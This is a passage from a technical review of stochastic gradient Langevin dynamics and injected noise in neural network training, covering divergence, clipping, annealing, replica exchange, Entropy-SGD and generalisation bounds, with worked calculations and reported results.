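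Reducing the step size does not remove the problem from the theory. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, proved that for a large class of processes with faster than linear growth, the mean squared error of the discretised process at a fixed time goes to infinity as the steps shrink. *Divergence of the multilevel Monte Carlo Euler method* (2011) states that the mean of every positive power of the discretised process's distance from zero also goes to infinity. In the quartic example, a weight far beyond the threshold is roughly cubed at each step, so its size grows doubly exponentially. Smaller steps make a crossing rarer, but they also give the weight more steps to grow before the fixed time, and the size of the explosion increases faster than its probability falls.

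Extremely rare runs dominate these averages, so the theorems do not mean that a typical run fails. A chain can sample well near a minimum for far longer than anyone would run it. Hitchcock and Hoogland obtained useful local measurements in networks with up to about 100 million weights, and they describe explaining this success as an open theoretical problem. In practice, a chain usually explodes because η is too large for the local curvature, which is easy to notice because the loss overflows within a few steps.

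### What the remedies do to the target distribution

Taming shrinks the gradient step where the weights are large. The version by Lovas and colleagues, called TUSLA, also adds a penalty of strength a:

w ← w − η·(g + a‖w‖^(2r)·w) / (1 + sqrt(η)·‖w‖^(2r)) + sqrt(2ηT)·ξ

The numerator is the gradient of a penalised loss, which is the original loss plus a term proportional to ‖w‖^(2r+2). If the original gradient grows as ‖w‖^q, r must be at least q/2 + 1. If the original loss is already dissipative, the penalty can be dropped (a = 0). The target is the Gibbs distribution of the penalised loss, and taming adds only an error that vanishes as the step size shrinks. Lovas and colleagues prove that the distance to the target is at most a constant times sqrt(η), plus a term that decays exponentially with running time. The constant grows exponentially with a bound on the loss's downward curvature.

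For the quartic loss, q = 3 and 2r = 5. At w = 5 and η = 0.1 the denominator is about 989, so the gradient step moves the weight to 4.99 instead of −7.5. But the method is hard to use in a large network because the denominator depends on the length of the whole weight vector. A vector of ten million weights of typical size 0.05 has a length of about 158, which gives a denominator of about 30 billion at the same η. The gradient then contributes almost nothing to the update, while the injected noise keeps its full strength. To avoid this, η would have to be well below 10^−22.

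Gradient clipping is more common. Clipping the full gradient to a maximum length τ, with the noise unchanged, has the same effect as raising the local temperature by a factor of ‖∇L‖/τ wherever the gradient is longer than τ. For the quartic loss, the tails of the sampled density become exp(−τ|w|/T) instead of exp(−w⁴/(4T)). The full gradient has a typical length of sqrt(T·tr(H)) under the Gibbs distribution, so clipping rarely affects it if τ is well above that value, but mini-batch gradients can be much longer. Anyone who uses clipping while sampling should report how often gradients were clipped.

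Ge and colleagues clip each example's gradient separately, which helps protect privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result. Clipping can shift the centre of the distribution as well as widen it. Suppose the chain is at a minimum where one of ten examples has a gradient of −9 and the other nine have gradients of +1. The average gradient is zero, but clipping at τ = 1 changes it to +0.8, so the chain moves away from the minimum. Reducing η does not correct this error.

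Another option is to confine the weights to a ball of radius R by rejecting every move that leaves it. If the steps are small, this preserves the relative probabilities inside the ball and sets the probability outside it to zero. With smooth activations, the curvature inside the ball is bounded, though it can be high. In the two-weight example it reaches about 1.5R², so R = 10 already limits η to about 0.013.

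| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Distribution sampled with small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Weights drifting to infinity | Gibbs distribution with a Gaussian prior |
| Higher-order penalty and taming | Drift and overshooting | Gibbs distribution of the penalised loss |
| Clipping the full gradient | Overshooting | Wider than the target where clipping is active |
| Clipping each example's gradient | Overshooting and privacy | Possibly wider and centred elsewhere |
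| Rejecting moves out of a ball | Drift and explosion | Gibbs distribution restricted to the ball |

The Metropolis–Hastings test would also prevent explosions without changing the target, but it would require a full pass over the data for each move. In the quartic example, the move from 5 to −7.5 raises the loss from 156 to 791, so at T = 1 the test would almost certainly reject it.

### A guarantee for very wide networks

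None of these remedies shows that a network will reach a low loss in a reasonable time. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) prove such a result without a bound on the spectral gap. They study the Langevin diffusion in continuous time with full gradients, so there are no mini-batches and no step size. The network has one output, no biases and smooth activations such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. L is half the mean squared error, without the prior. The training inputs must be sufficiently distinct, but the labels only have to be bounded.

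Let r be the vector of errors on the N training examples and J the matrix of derivatives of the N outputs with respect to the weights. Then ∇L = Jᵀr/N, and

‖∇L‖² ≥ (2κ/N)·L

where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, a matrix known as the neural tangent kernel. As long as κ is positive, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero, so there are no bad local minima. In a network with m units per hidden layer, κ is very likely to be at least of order m when the weights are random.

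Earlier proofs kept κ large by showing that the weights stay near their starting point, which is difficult when noise keeps pushing them away. Tsipory and colleagues instead bound how far the distribution of the weights can move from the initial distribution. They choose the weight decay so that the prior is identical to the distribution of the initial weights. The Gibbs density, which is the diffusion's long-run density, is then the initial density multiplied by exp(−L/T) and rescaled. Their argument uses an analogue of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that a suitable divergence between the diffusion's current distribution and its long-run distribution never increases. Since the initial and long-run distributions differ only by the rescaled factor exp(−L/T), the distribution at any time in between can't be too different from the initial one either.

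The exact statement is a change-of-measure inequality. For every non-negative function φ of the weights, every α > 1 and every time t,

E_t[φ] ≤ (E_0[exp(2(α−1)L/T)])^(1/(2α)) · (E_0[φ^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

where E_0 is the average over initial weights and E_t the average at time t. The first factor stays bounded only if α − 1 is at most of order T. If φ is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, an event with initial probability p therefore has a probability of at most about p^(cT) at any later time, for some constant c and up to a constant factor.

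This determines how wide the network must be. At the start, the probability that κ is too small is about exp(−m/(N log N)), ignoring constants. Raising it to a power of order T gives exp(−mT/(N log N)), which is small only if the width m is well above (N log N)/T. At T = 1/N, the width must be of order N², up to logarithms. For N = 50,000, that is 2.5 billion units in a hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer that takes the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image would then have about 7.7 trillion weights. The logarithmic factors in the theorem make both figures about 100 times larger.

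For a network this wide, with the usual scaling of weights, the theorem gives

E[L(t)] ≤ (E[L(0)] − F)·exp(−c·m·t/N) + F

The decay rate does not contain T, whereas the spectral gap can shrink exponentially as T falls. The loss floor F, which remains because the noise never stops, is of order NT with one hidden layer and N²T with more. The order NT matches the earlier rule that each direction the data constrain adds about T/2 to the data loss, since N outputs can constrain at most N directions. Raginsky and colleagues' bound on the excess training loss instead grows with the number of weights, which is far larger than N here.

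At temperature T = 1/N, a loss floor of order NT is of order one, about the same as the loss at the start of training. If the hidden constants are 1, guaranteeing a loss of 0.01 requires T = 0.01/N and a width of 100N², which is 250 billion units for N = 50,000. With more than one hidden layer, T has to be of order 1/N² and the width of order N³, or about 10^14 units.

The width might come down with a better proof, but the temperature cannot rise much above 1/N for arbitrary labels. Tsipory and colleagues cite a bound on the generalisation gap, which is at most about

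sqrt((L₀/T + log(N/δ)) / (2N))

with probability 1 − δ, where L₀ is the average initial loss. If T shrinks more slowly than 1/N, this gap goes to zero as N grows. A low training loss on random labels would then imply a low loss on new random labels, which is impossible.

The theorem does not show that noise makes training easier. Comparable proofs for training without noise require a width of order N^(5/3) with one hidden layer (68 million units for N = 50,000) and N² for some deeper networks. The proof needs noise to keep the distribution close to the initial one, but the noise also causes the loss floor. For one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues prove that switching off the noise after a while lets the loss fall to zero. The probability that this works tends to 1 as N grows if the input dimension is well below sqrt(N).

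To test whether training leaves the region where the network is almost linear in its weights, they trained a tanh network with 160,000 hidden units on ten images of handwritten digits, with 1/T equal to 100, 500, 1,000 or infinity. With noise, the direction of J changed substantially during training. The loss levelled off at values proportional to T, as the theory predicts.

However, the evidence for a departure from the linear regime is mixed. When Tsipory and colleagues trained a linearised copy of the network with the same noise, the two weight vectors kept almost the same direction, with a cosine distance of about 10^−6. But at high enough noise the real network reached a lower loss than the copy, so the small differences in weights affected its predictions. A change in J also does not prove that a network has learned useful features, because random drift changes J too.

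The proof does not work under the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over hidden units and very wide networks can learn new features. Under this scaling, the weight decay requires 1/T to be at least of order Nm, while the argument about κ still requires m to be at least of order N/T. Together, these conditions require 1/T to be at least of order N²/T, which is impossible for large N. Other theories cover noisy training under this scaling, but their convergence rates generally depend on constants that can shrink exponentially as T falls.

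### Guarantees that assume more

The exponential decay in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, mentioned earlier, holds while the weights stay near their starting point. Multiplying the network's output by a large factor α keeps them there, because small changes in the weights can then fit the data. The weights leave this neighbourhood with probability at most of order 1/α. The chance of leaving adds an error to the expected loss, which can be made to shrink almost as fast as 1/α.

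Despite its name, this process models only mini-batch noise, not injected noise. The size of the noise depends on the current weights and goes to zero at a perfect fit, so the result does not carry over to SGLD at a fixed temperature, where the noise never stops and the weights keep drifting in flat directions.

The guaranteed rate can also be slow. Oberweis and Cayci simulated a network with 600 hidden units on 800 examples, and the reference curve based on their theory decays as exp(−0.000126·t). At their step size of 0.01, the curve takes about 790,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel levelled off above zero for large α but kept falling for α = 1/8.

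Ge and colleagues give a guarantee for the loss on new data in regression with deep ReLU networks. If the true function has smoothness s and q inputs, and the network has a suitable size, the excess loss falls with the number of training examples N as N^(−2s/(2s+q)), up to logarithms. This is the best possible rate for such functions. With s = 2 and q = 10, reducing the excess loss tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data.

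The guarantee assumes that SGLD reaches a training loss within about d/N of the lowest possible. Ge and colleagues do not analyse this optimisation error, so their theorem cannot show that training succeeds. The theorem also assumes that the gradients stay small for most of the run. The proof compares SGLD with a process that has the same noise but no gradients. In each step, both make Gaussian moves with variance 2ηT, but their means differ by ηg, where g is the gradient. This adds η‖g‖²/(4T) to the relative entropy, a measure of how different the two processes are.

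The bound on new data contains the total relative entropy divided by N. At T = 1/N, this term equals a quarter of the sum of η‖g‖². For 10,000 steps at η = 0.1 with gradients of length 1, it is 250, which is too large to be a useful bound on the loss. Raising T makes the term smaller but conflicts with the assumption about training. By the earlier dT/2 rule, T must be below 2/N to keep the excess training loss below d/N.

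### SGLD as a model of ordinary training

Theorists often study SGLD because its long-run distribution has a simple formula, then apply the results to networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam. The formula can show which solutions are most probable for a given dataset and prior, but not whether SGD or Adam finds them.

Stochastic gradient descent does not generally sample a Gibbs distribution at any temperature. In the earlier quadratic example with C ≈ h, its weights have the same variance, η/(2b), in every direction. The average excess loss in a direction is therefore hη/(4b), so a direction with curvature 10 contributes 100 times as much as one with curvature 0.1, whereas under the Gibbs distribution both contribute T/2. If a network fits every example perfectly with squared error, mini-batch noise disappears and stochastic gradient descent stops, while SGLD keeps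 moving among the perfect fits. Tsipory and colleagues present their diffusion as a way to isolate the effect of noise, not as an exact copy of ordinary training.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* tests its theory against both networks sampled with SGLD and networks trained with Adam. The networks have a single attention layer, which sets how much each position in a sequence draws on every other position, and they learn to copy the previous symbol. The theory gives the most probable attention pattern for a given number of training sequences. With standard softmax attention, it predicts a sudden switch from uniform attention to copying at about 300 sequences. Both the SGLD and Adam networks switched close to the predicted point, and every Adam run reached the global minimum.

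For linear attention, a simplified version of attention, the theory predicts a gradual change. The discarded Adam runs mentioned earlier used linear attention. SGLD also deviated from the prediction for a while near the change, probably because the distribution widens there.

These results support conclusions about how the learned solution depends on the amount of data. They do not show that copying appears suddenly during a single training run, because the theory does not include training time. Individual runs also do not follow the slope of the theory's simplified landscape, because training takes place in the full space of weights. The theory cannot predict how often Adam gets stuck, so a comparison with ordinary training should report how many runs it excludes.

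## Adding decaying or local noise to improve training

Injected noise that is meant only to help find good weights can fade during training or act only in an inner loop. In theory, training is guaranteed to reach a global minimum if the noise fades extremely slowly, but such a schedule takes too long to be practical. In experiments, schedules that fade faster have mainly helped networks that trained badly without noise.

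### What slow cooling guarantees

Simulated annealing runs the Langevin diffusion while lowering the temperature T towards zero. The name comes from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets a metal form larger crystals.

Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization*, describe how slow the cooling has to be. Let E* be the critical depth, roughly the largest climb needed to get from a local minimum to the global one, and let the temperature after time t be

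T = E / ln t

The probability of being within any fixed distance of the minimum loss tends to 1 if E is larger than E*, but not if E is smaller. Escape times grow as exp(E*/T), so the chance of escape per unit of time under this schedule is about t^(−E*/E). The sum of these chances over all time is infinite when E exceeds E* and finite when E is below it, so the weights may never escape if E is too small.

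The guarantee is very weak for any run of realistic length. Tang and Zhou bound the probability of an excess loss above δ by a constant times t^(−r), where r is essentially the smaller of δ/E and ½(1 − E*/E). For a critical depth E* = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the best choice is E = 0.012, which gives r = 1/12. Making the bound ten times smaller requires a run 10^12 times as long. Their estimate of the constant also grows exponentially with the number of weights.

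After a million units of time, this schedule has cooled only to T = 0.00087. A network with 10 million weights would still have an excess loss of more than 4,000 by the dT/2 rule. Cooling to the posterior temperature for 50,000 examples would take more than 10^260 units of time.

In a discrete chain, the step size must shrink as well. Step sizes proportional to k^(−θ), where k is the step number, satisfy Tang and Zhou's conditions if θ is above ½ and at most 1. Even with θ close to ½ and a first step of 1, covering a million units of time takes about 250 billion steps. With θ = 1, elapsed time grows only as log k, which is why Gelfand and Mitter's schedule cools as slowly as 1/log log k.

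*Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) proves that annealing with momentum, like annealing without it, converges under slow logarithmic cooling and can fail under faster cooling. A faster schedule may still reach a good region often enough to be useful, and every practical method relies on this.

The noise has to fade eventually, because keeping the best of many noisy samples is a poor substitute for reducing the noise. Kontoyiannis and Meyn show that the excess loss of the best of n independent Gibbs draws falls only as n^(−2/d), where d is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, halving the excess loss takes about 2^500 times as many draws, while gradient descent from a single draw can halve it in a few steps.

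### Gradient noise that fades early

Neelakantan and colleagues used a much faster schedule in 2015. They added Gaussian noise to every gradient, with variance

σ² = η₀ / (1 + t)^0.55

where t counts steps and η₀ was 0.01, 0.3 or 1. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) passed the technique on to practitioners as a help with poor initialisation and with very deep or complex networks.

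The main experiment used a network with 20 hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, trained on MNIST with plain stochastic gradient descent. Each setting had 40 runs with η₀ = 0.01, half at a learning rate of 0.1 and half at 0.01. The poor initialisation gave all weights a standard deviation of 0.1, and the good ones used published formulas for ReLU networks.

| Start of training | Average accuracy, no noise | Average accuracy, noise | Best run, no noise | Best run, noise |
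|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor initialisation | 43.1% | 52.7% | 89.9% | 96.7% |
| Poor initialisation, gradients clipped at 10 | 51.6% | 53.6% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| First good initialisation, clipped at 10 | 92.1% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Second good initialisation, clipped at 10 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| All weights zero, clipped at 10 | 10.1% | 49.7% | 11.4% | 94.5% |

A good initialisation raised the average by about 40 points, and adding noise gave no further improvement. With a poor initialisation, clipping alone gave most of the improvement that noise did. Noise also did not help a network with five layers.

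This noise matters only briefly, as its temperature T = ησ²/2 shows. With a learning rate of 0.1, T starts at 0.0005, 30 times the posterior temperature for 60,000 images. It drops below the posterior temperature after about 480 steps, less than one pass through the data with batches of 100. With a learning rate of 0.01, this takes only seven steps.

The noise is too weak and too short-lived to carry networks over any but low barriers, though Neelakantan and colleagues suspected that it helps them escape local minima. By the one-dimensional escape formula with curvatures set to 1, a network can cross a barrier of about 0.001 in mean loss in 480 steps at the starting temperature.

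A simpler explanation is that the noise corrects initial weights that are too small. With 50 inputs per ReLU unit and a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical signal halves at each hidden layer, so it shrinks about 500,000-fold across the network. A standard deviation of 0.2 would have kept it steady. Over the first 480 steps, the injected noise alone adds a random change of about 0.06 to each weight, which makes the weights large enough overall to strengthen the final signal about 17-fold. When all weights start at zero, no gradient reaches the hidden layers, and any random disturbance will get training started.

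The stronger evidence comes from architectures that had no good initialisation formula. Neural Programmer answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of built-in operations. Neelakantan and colleagues trained it with and without noise, using 72 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds for each. With noise, 9 of the 216 runs reached full accuracy, compared with 1 of 216 without. If noise made no difference and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. On harder tables with five columns, noise raised the tuned model's accuracy from 95.3% to 98.7%.

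Two other tests had larger samples. A network that learns to follow pointers through computer memory succeeded in 11.3% of 300 runs with noise and 1.3% without. The Neural GPU was trained to multiply 20-digit binary numbers and tested on 200-digit ones. In a search with 7,290 runs, 58 models had an error below 1% with noise, compared with 28 without. Even with noise, more than 99% of the runs had an error of 1% or higher.

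The gains were smaller with a better training procedure. For memory networks, which answer questions about short texts, noise cut the validation error from 19.5% to 16.6% in one-stage training. With the usual two-stage procedure, noise lowered the error only from 10.9% to 10.8%.

### Later tests

Later comparisons mostly agree that the benefit of added noise depends on network depth and initialisation. *Convergence of Langevin-Simulated Annealing algorithms with multiplicative noise* (2021) compares several optimisers with and without added noise on MNIST. Noise brought no significant gain for shallow networks. In a deep network with a poor initialisation, Adam took some time to leave the neighbourhood of its starting point, and adding noise helped it leave faster.

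*Langevin algorithms for very deep Neural Networks with application to image classification* (Bras, 2022) reports the same pattern, with larger gains in deeper networks. Bras also proposes Layer Langevin, which adds noise only to the deepest layers. *Langevin algorithms for Markovian Neural Networks and Deep Stochastic control* (2022) covers control problems, where a network chooses an action at each of many time steps. It reports faster training or a lower loss in many cases, but no significant improvement in others, including an oil-drilling problem. With several control networks, adding noise to 10–30% of the layers generally worked better than adding it to all of them, which sometimes did worse than adding none.

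*Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size* (2025) found that Langevin training and AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, performed about equally well on two-layer networks.

Recent work often adds the noise at a different point in the update. Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, perturb the weights, compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights, so the noise does not accumulate in the weights as it does in SGLD. On average, the method follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is L averaged over nearby weights.

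On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, this method cut the test error of a small convolutional network from 69.9% to 62.4%. On two text classification tasks, the best of four kinds of noise lowered the error by at most 0.11 percentage points. Equal noise for all weights did about as well as more elaborate versions, and averaging the gradient over up to 128 perturbations did not help. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is large, but the baseline was very weak. Because the result concerns test error, it does not show that noise made the training loss easier to minimise.

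*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes the same kind of perturbation for language models, but to make them less sensitive to small changes in their weights rather than to help them escape a bad start. None of the comparisons of gradient noise described above used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers usually have normalisation layers and start from well-tested initialisations, the conditions in which gradient noise helped least, so it seems unlikely to benefit them much.

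### Running a hot and a cold chain together

Instead of lowering one chain's temperature over time, replica exchange runs a cold chain at T₁ and a hot one at T₂ side by side. The hot chain explores, the cold chain settles into low regions, and from time to time they swap weights. The swap probability is the smaller of 1 and

S = exp((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)·(L(w₁) − L(w₂)))

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the cold and hot chains. The chains always swap if the cold one has the higher loss. Otherwise they swap with a probability that falls as the hot chain's loss rises above the cold chain's.

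S is the ratio of the joint Gibbs density after the swap to the density before it, so swapping leaves the long-run distribution of both chains unchanged. *Accelerating Nonconvex Learning via Replica Exchange Langevin Diffusion* (2020) proves this for the continuous-time process, however often the chains attempt to swap.

Swaps are rare in large networks. Near a quadratic minimum, the hot chain's average loss exceeds the cold chain's by d(T₂ − T₁)/2. With 10 million weights, T₁ at the posterior temperature for 50,000 examples and T₂ five times higher, the difference is 400, and S is practically zero. A correct sampler would need many temperatures between the two.

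Mini-batches cause another problem, because S requires the full training loss. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Non-convex Learning via Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, estimate the loss from a batch and correct for the resulting bias. If each estimate has a Gaussian error of variance v, putting the estimates into the exponential makes S too large on average, since errors upwards count for more than errors downwards. The corrected rule is

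S = exp(a·(L̂(w₁) − L̂(w₂) − a·v)), with a = 1/T₁ − 1/T₂

where L̂ is the estimated loss. This is right on average, but the correction can be so large that swaps stop. With the temperatures above, a batch of 256 and single-example losses with a standard deviation of 1, a·v is about 156. The cold chain's estimated loss would have to be 156 higher than the hot chain's before a swap became certain.

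Deng and colleagues also found that the correction was thousands of times larger than the loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so they divided it by a factor F. In a test on two well-separated Gaussian peaks, no swaps occurred in 100,000 iterations with F = 1, and F = 2 gave the best samples although the swap rate was only 0.4%. Larger factors gave more swaps but distorted the distribution more. For the image networks, the best initial value of F was 300,000.

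With so little correction left, the algorithm is closer to a training trick than to a sampler. In the notation used here, the image runs started at T₁ = 0.0000002 and T₂ = 0.000001, so even the hot chain was at one-twentieth of the posterior's temperature. At these temperatures a is 4 million, and the rule in effect moves the cold chain to the hot chain's weights when those weights have a clearly lower estimated loss. The hot chain also had a learning rate 1.5 times higher. Mini-batch noise contributed about 300 times as much to the hot chain's temperature as the injected noise did, if C = 1 as in the earlier examples and momentum is ignored.

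All of the networks used momentum, and Deng and colleagues averaged predictions over saved weights. The test accuracies were:

| Network and data | SGD with momentum | One noisy chain | Two chains with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 94.21% | 94.22% | 94.62% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 72.45% | 72.49% | 74.14% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 97.33% | 97.32% | 97.42% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 83.79% | 83.76% | 84.38% |

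WRN-28-10 is a much larger, wider residual network. A single noisy chain did no better than ordinary training, so the injected noise alone had no measurable benefit. The gain came from running two chains together, which requires two gradients per step instead of one. Two runs without injected noise, one at a higher learning rate, with occasional swaps between them, would show whether the noise matters.

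### Entropy-SGD

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, use SGLD inside a training algorithm to look for wide valleys, which they expected to generalise better than narrow ones. Instead of L(w), the algorithm tries to maximise the local entropy, which is large if many weight settings near w have a low loss. In the notation used here, up to a constant,

F(w) = T·log ∫ exp(−(L(w′) + (γ/2)·‖w′ − w‖²)/T) dw′

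The second term in the exponent localises the integral. A large γ restricts it to weights w′ close to w, and a small γ lets it cover a wider region.

Differentiating gives a simple direction in which to move:

−∇F(w) = γ·(w − average of w′)

The average is over the distribution inside the integral, so SGLD can estimate it. One round of the algorithm works as follows.

1. Copy the current weights w into w′, and start a running average μ at w.
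2. Take 5 to 20 SGLD steps with w′, each on a new mini-batch with gradient g: w′ ← w′ − η′·(g + γ(w′ − w)) + sqrt(2η′T)·ξ. After each step, replace μ by 0.25μ + 0.75w′.
3. Move the real weights towards the average: w ← w − η·(w − μ).

During training, γ usually rises, so the search covers smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. In the image experiments η started at 1, which would have replaced w with μ if the outer loop had not also used momentum. Each new w′ has a weight of 75% in μ, so μ stays close to the last inner step. Apart from the effect of the outer momentum, the algorithm then behaves much like ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a slight pull back to the start of each round.

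A quadratic bowl shows what the objective rewards. For L = ½hw², the negative local entropy is, apart from a constant,

½·(hγ/(h + γ))·w² + (T/2)·log(h + γ)

The first term is a flatter bowl whose curvature never exceeds γ, which allows larger outer steps. The second term favours wide valleys, and its strength is proportional to T.

Chaudhari and colleagues define local entropy with T = 1, but their algorithm multiplies the noise by a factor ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the actual temperature is T = ε²/2. For their CIFAR-10 network, with 1.6 million weights and ε = 0.0001, the temperature is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 1/4,000 of the posterior's. At this temperature, the algorithm has almost no preference for wide valleys. Even if one valley had ten times less curvature than another in every direction, its width would make up for only about 0.009 in mean loss.

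The reported results, counting each inner step as a full training step, were:

| Network and task | Entropy-SGD: error or perplexity | Passes through the data | SGD or Adam: error or perplexity | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.37% | 120 | 1.39% | 66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.50% | 80 | 0.51% | 100 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 7.81% | 160 | 7.71% | 180 |
| Recurrent, words of news text | 77.7 | 25 | 78.6 | 55 |
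| Recurrent, characters of *War and Peace* | 1.217 | 25 | 1.226 | 40 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word or character, so lower is better. On images, accuracy was the same within the spread between runs. On text, Entropy-SGD reached slightly lower perplexity after about half as many passes through the data. Momentum was important for the text results, and the word-level baseline didn't use it, so the speed-up may not come from local entropy. Plain SGLD did much worse on CIFAR-10, with an error of 9.89% after 500 passes.

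### How Entropy-SGD can overfit

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, worked out what maximising local entropy means statistically. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the expected error on new data of a classifier with random weights. Leaving out constants, the bound for weights drawn from a distribution Q is

(average training loss under Q) + T·KL(Q‖P)

where P is a prior distribution and KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P. For a fixed P, the best Q has density proportional to P·exp(−L/T), and the bound is then −T·log of the average of exp(−L/T) under P. If P is a Gaussian centred on w with variance T/γ, this equals the negative local entropy up to a constant. Entropy-SGD therefore chooses the centre of the prior that makes the bound smallest.

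But the bound holds only if the prior P does not depend on the training data. Entropy-SGD fits P to that data, so the guarantee its objective seems to offer is invalid, and nothing in the objective prevents overfitting.

Dziugaite and Roy tested this with random labels on a two-class version of MNIST, where no classifier can label more than half of new data correctly on average. Entropy-SGD fitted the random labels when ε was 0.005 or lower, which includes the range Chaudhari and colleagues used. At ε = 0.01, about three times the posterior temperature, it did not overfit random labels and still learned the real ones, but its test error was higher than stochastic gradient descent's.

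The small noise also undermines a theoretical argument for the method. Chaudhari and colleagues argued that local entropy is smoother than the original loss, but their analysis left out ε. Dziugaite and Roy calculate that dividing the noise by 1,000 to 10,000 makes the relevant smoothness constant about a million to 100 million times larger, so it no longer follows that local entropy is smoother.

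Entropy-SGLD, a variant of Entropy-SGD, also adds noise to the outer step. This limits how much the prior can depend on any one example, so a looser PAC-Bayes bound holds if the chain has converged. At temperature T = 1/sqrt(N), about 245 times the posterior temperature, it did not fit random labels even after thousands of passes. On real labels its test error was about 2%, with almost no generalisation gap. But it learned much more slowly than Entropy-SGD, and its test error was 5–10 times that of stochastic gradient descent.

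### When to try it and what to compare it with

Decaying gradient noise is worth trying when runs stall early at a high training loss, or when a few random seeds succeed while most fail. Better initialisation, gradient clipping and a learning rate that rises gradually at the start should come first, since the noise may add nothing once they are in place. If every run already reaches a low training loss, there is no training failure for this kind of noise to fix.

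It is better to add the noise after clipping, as Neelakantan and colleagues did, and to switch it off before training ends so that the final loss does not include its effect. Adam rescales the noise, so the temperature formula does not apply with that optimiser.

The basic control for added noise is the same code with the noise set to zero. Both versions should use the same seeds, learning-rate schedule, total number of gradients and number of hyperparameter trials. When each run either succeeds or fails, the study should report the share of successful runs rather than the best run. Telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs with noise and 200 without.

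Another control should remove only the continuing noise. For decaying gradient noise, this means using larger initial weights or one random perturbation at the start. For replica exchange, it means two ordinary runs with the same learning rates and swaps, and for Entropy-SGD, the same two loops with T = 0. If this control does equally well, it is the better choice because it has fewer settings to tune.

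## Whether added noise improves test performance

Injected noise limits how much a network can depend on any one training example, which limits the generalisation gap. But it also raises the training error, and in direct tests the test error has mostly stayed the same or risen. Mini-batch noise has helped test performance more, because it acts mainly in steep directions of the loss, but explicit regularisation can apparently have the same effect.

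### How noise hides a single example

Take two full-batch SGLD runs on datasets that differ in one example, and suppose that no single-example gradient is longer than G. Swapping the example changes the gradient of L by at most 2G/N. One step from the same weights therefore gives two Gaussian distributions with variance 2ηT in every direction and centres at most 2ηG/N apart. Their relative entropy is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance:

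(2ηG/N)² / (4ηT) = ηG²/(N²T)

The contributions of successive steps to the relative entropy add up to KηG²/(N²T) after K steps. The relative entropy of the final weights can't exceed this total, because the final weights are only part of the path.

With η = 0.1, G = 1, N = 50,000 and T = 1/N, swapping the example moves the centre by at most 0.000004 per step, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.002. After 100,000 steps the relative entropy is at most 0.2.

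Suppose the loss used for testing lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the expected loss on any example to the square root of half the relative entropy, which is 0.32 here. A training example differs from a new one only because the run has used it, so the expected generalisation gap has the same limit. The test error is then at most 32 percentage points above the training error on average. That is already a weak guarantee, and modest changes make it empty:

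| Setting | Relative entropy | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| A tenth of the temperature | 2 | 1.0 |
| Ten times as many steps | 2 | 1.0 |
| Gradients up to length 10 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Batches of 128 instead of all the data | 78 | 6.2 |

Any value of 1 or more is useless for an error rate. The last row is so large because an example changes the gradient of any batch containing it by up to 2G/b. Most batches don't contain the example, but each step still adds ηG²/(bNT) on average, which is N/b times the full-batch amount.

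The bound is loose because it counts every step equally, although later steps can erase the effect of earlier ones. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, replacing one training example moves the minimum by at most 2G/(Nh), and the weights have variance T/h around the minimum. The relative entropy between the two equilibrium distributions is therefore at most 2G²/(N²hT). With h = 1 and the first row's settings, this is 0.00004, which is 1/5,000 of the bound calculated for 100,000 steps.

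### Bounds that use more of the run

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) derived bounds of this kind for non-convex losses in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* without assuming that the chain mixes, whereas the stability result of Raginsky and colleagues concerns a draw from the Gibbs distribution itself. Mou and colleagues explain the benefit of noise with a run that comes close to a ridge between two valleys. Changing one training example can change which valley the run enters if there is no noise, but with noise, runs on the original and changed datasets enter each valley with similar probabilities.

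For batches of one example, their bound shrinks as 1/N at a fixed temperature T, but only if the step size is below about 0.69T/D², where D is the largest difference between two examples' gradients. With T = 1/50,000 and D = 1, the limit is 0.000014. For larger steps, the proof relies only on the 1/N chance of drawing the swapped example. Each step can then add as much as 1/N to the bound, so after N steps, or one pass through the data, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

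Their second approach compares the run with a process that has the same noise and weight decay but no data, much as Ge and colleagues do. Weight decay makes the influence of old gradients fade. In continuous time, and without small logarithmic terms, the gap is at most

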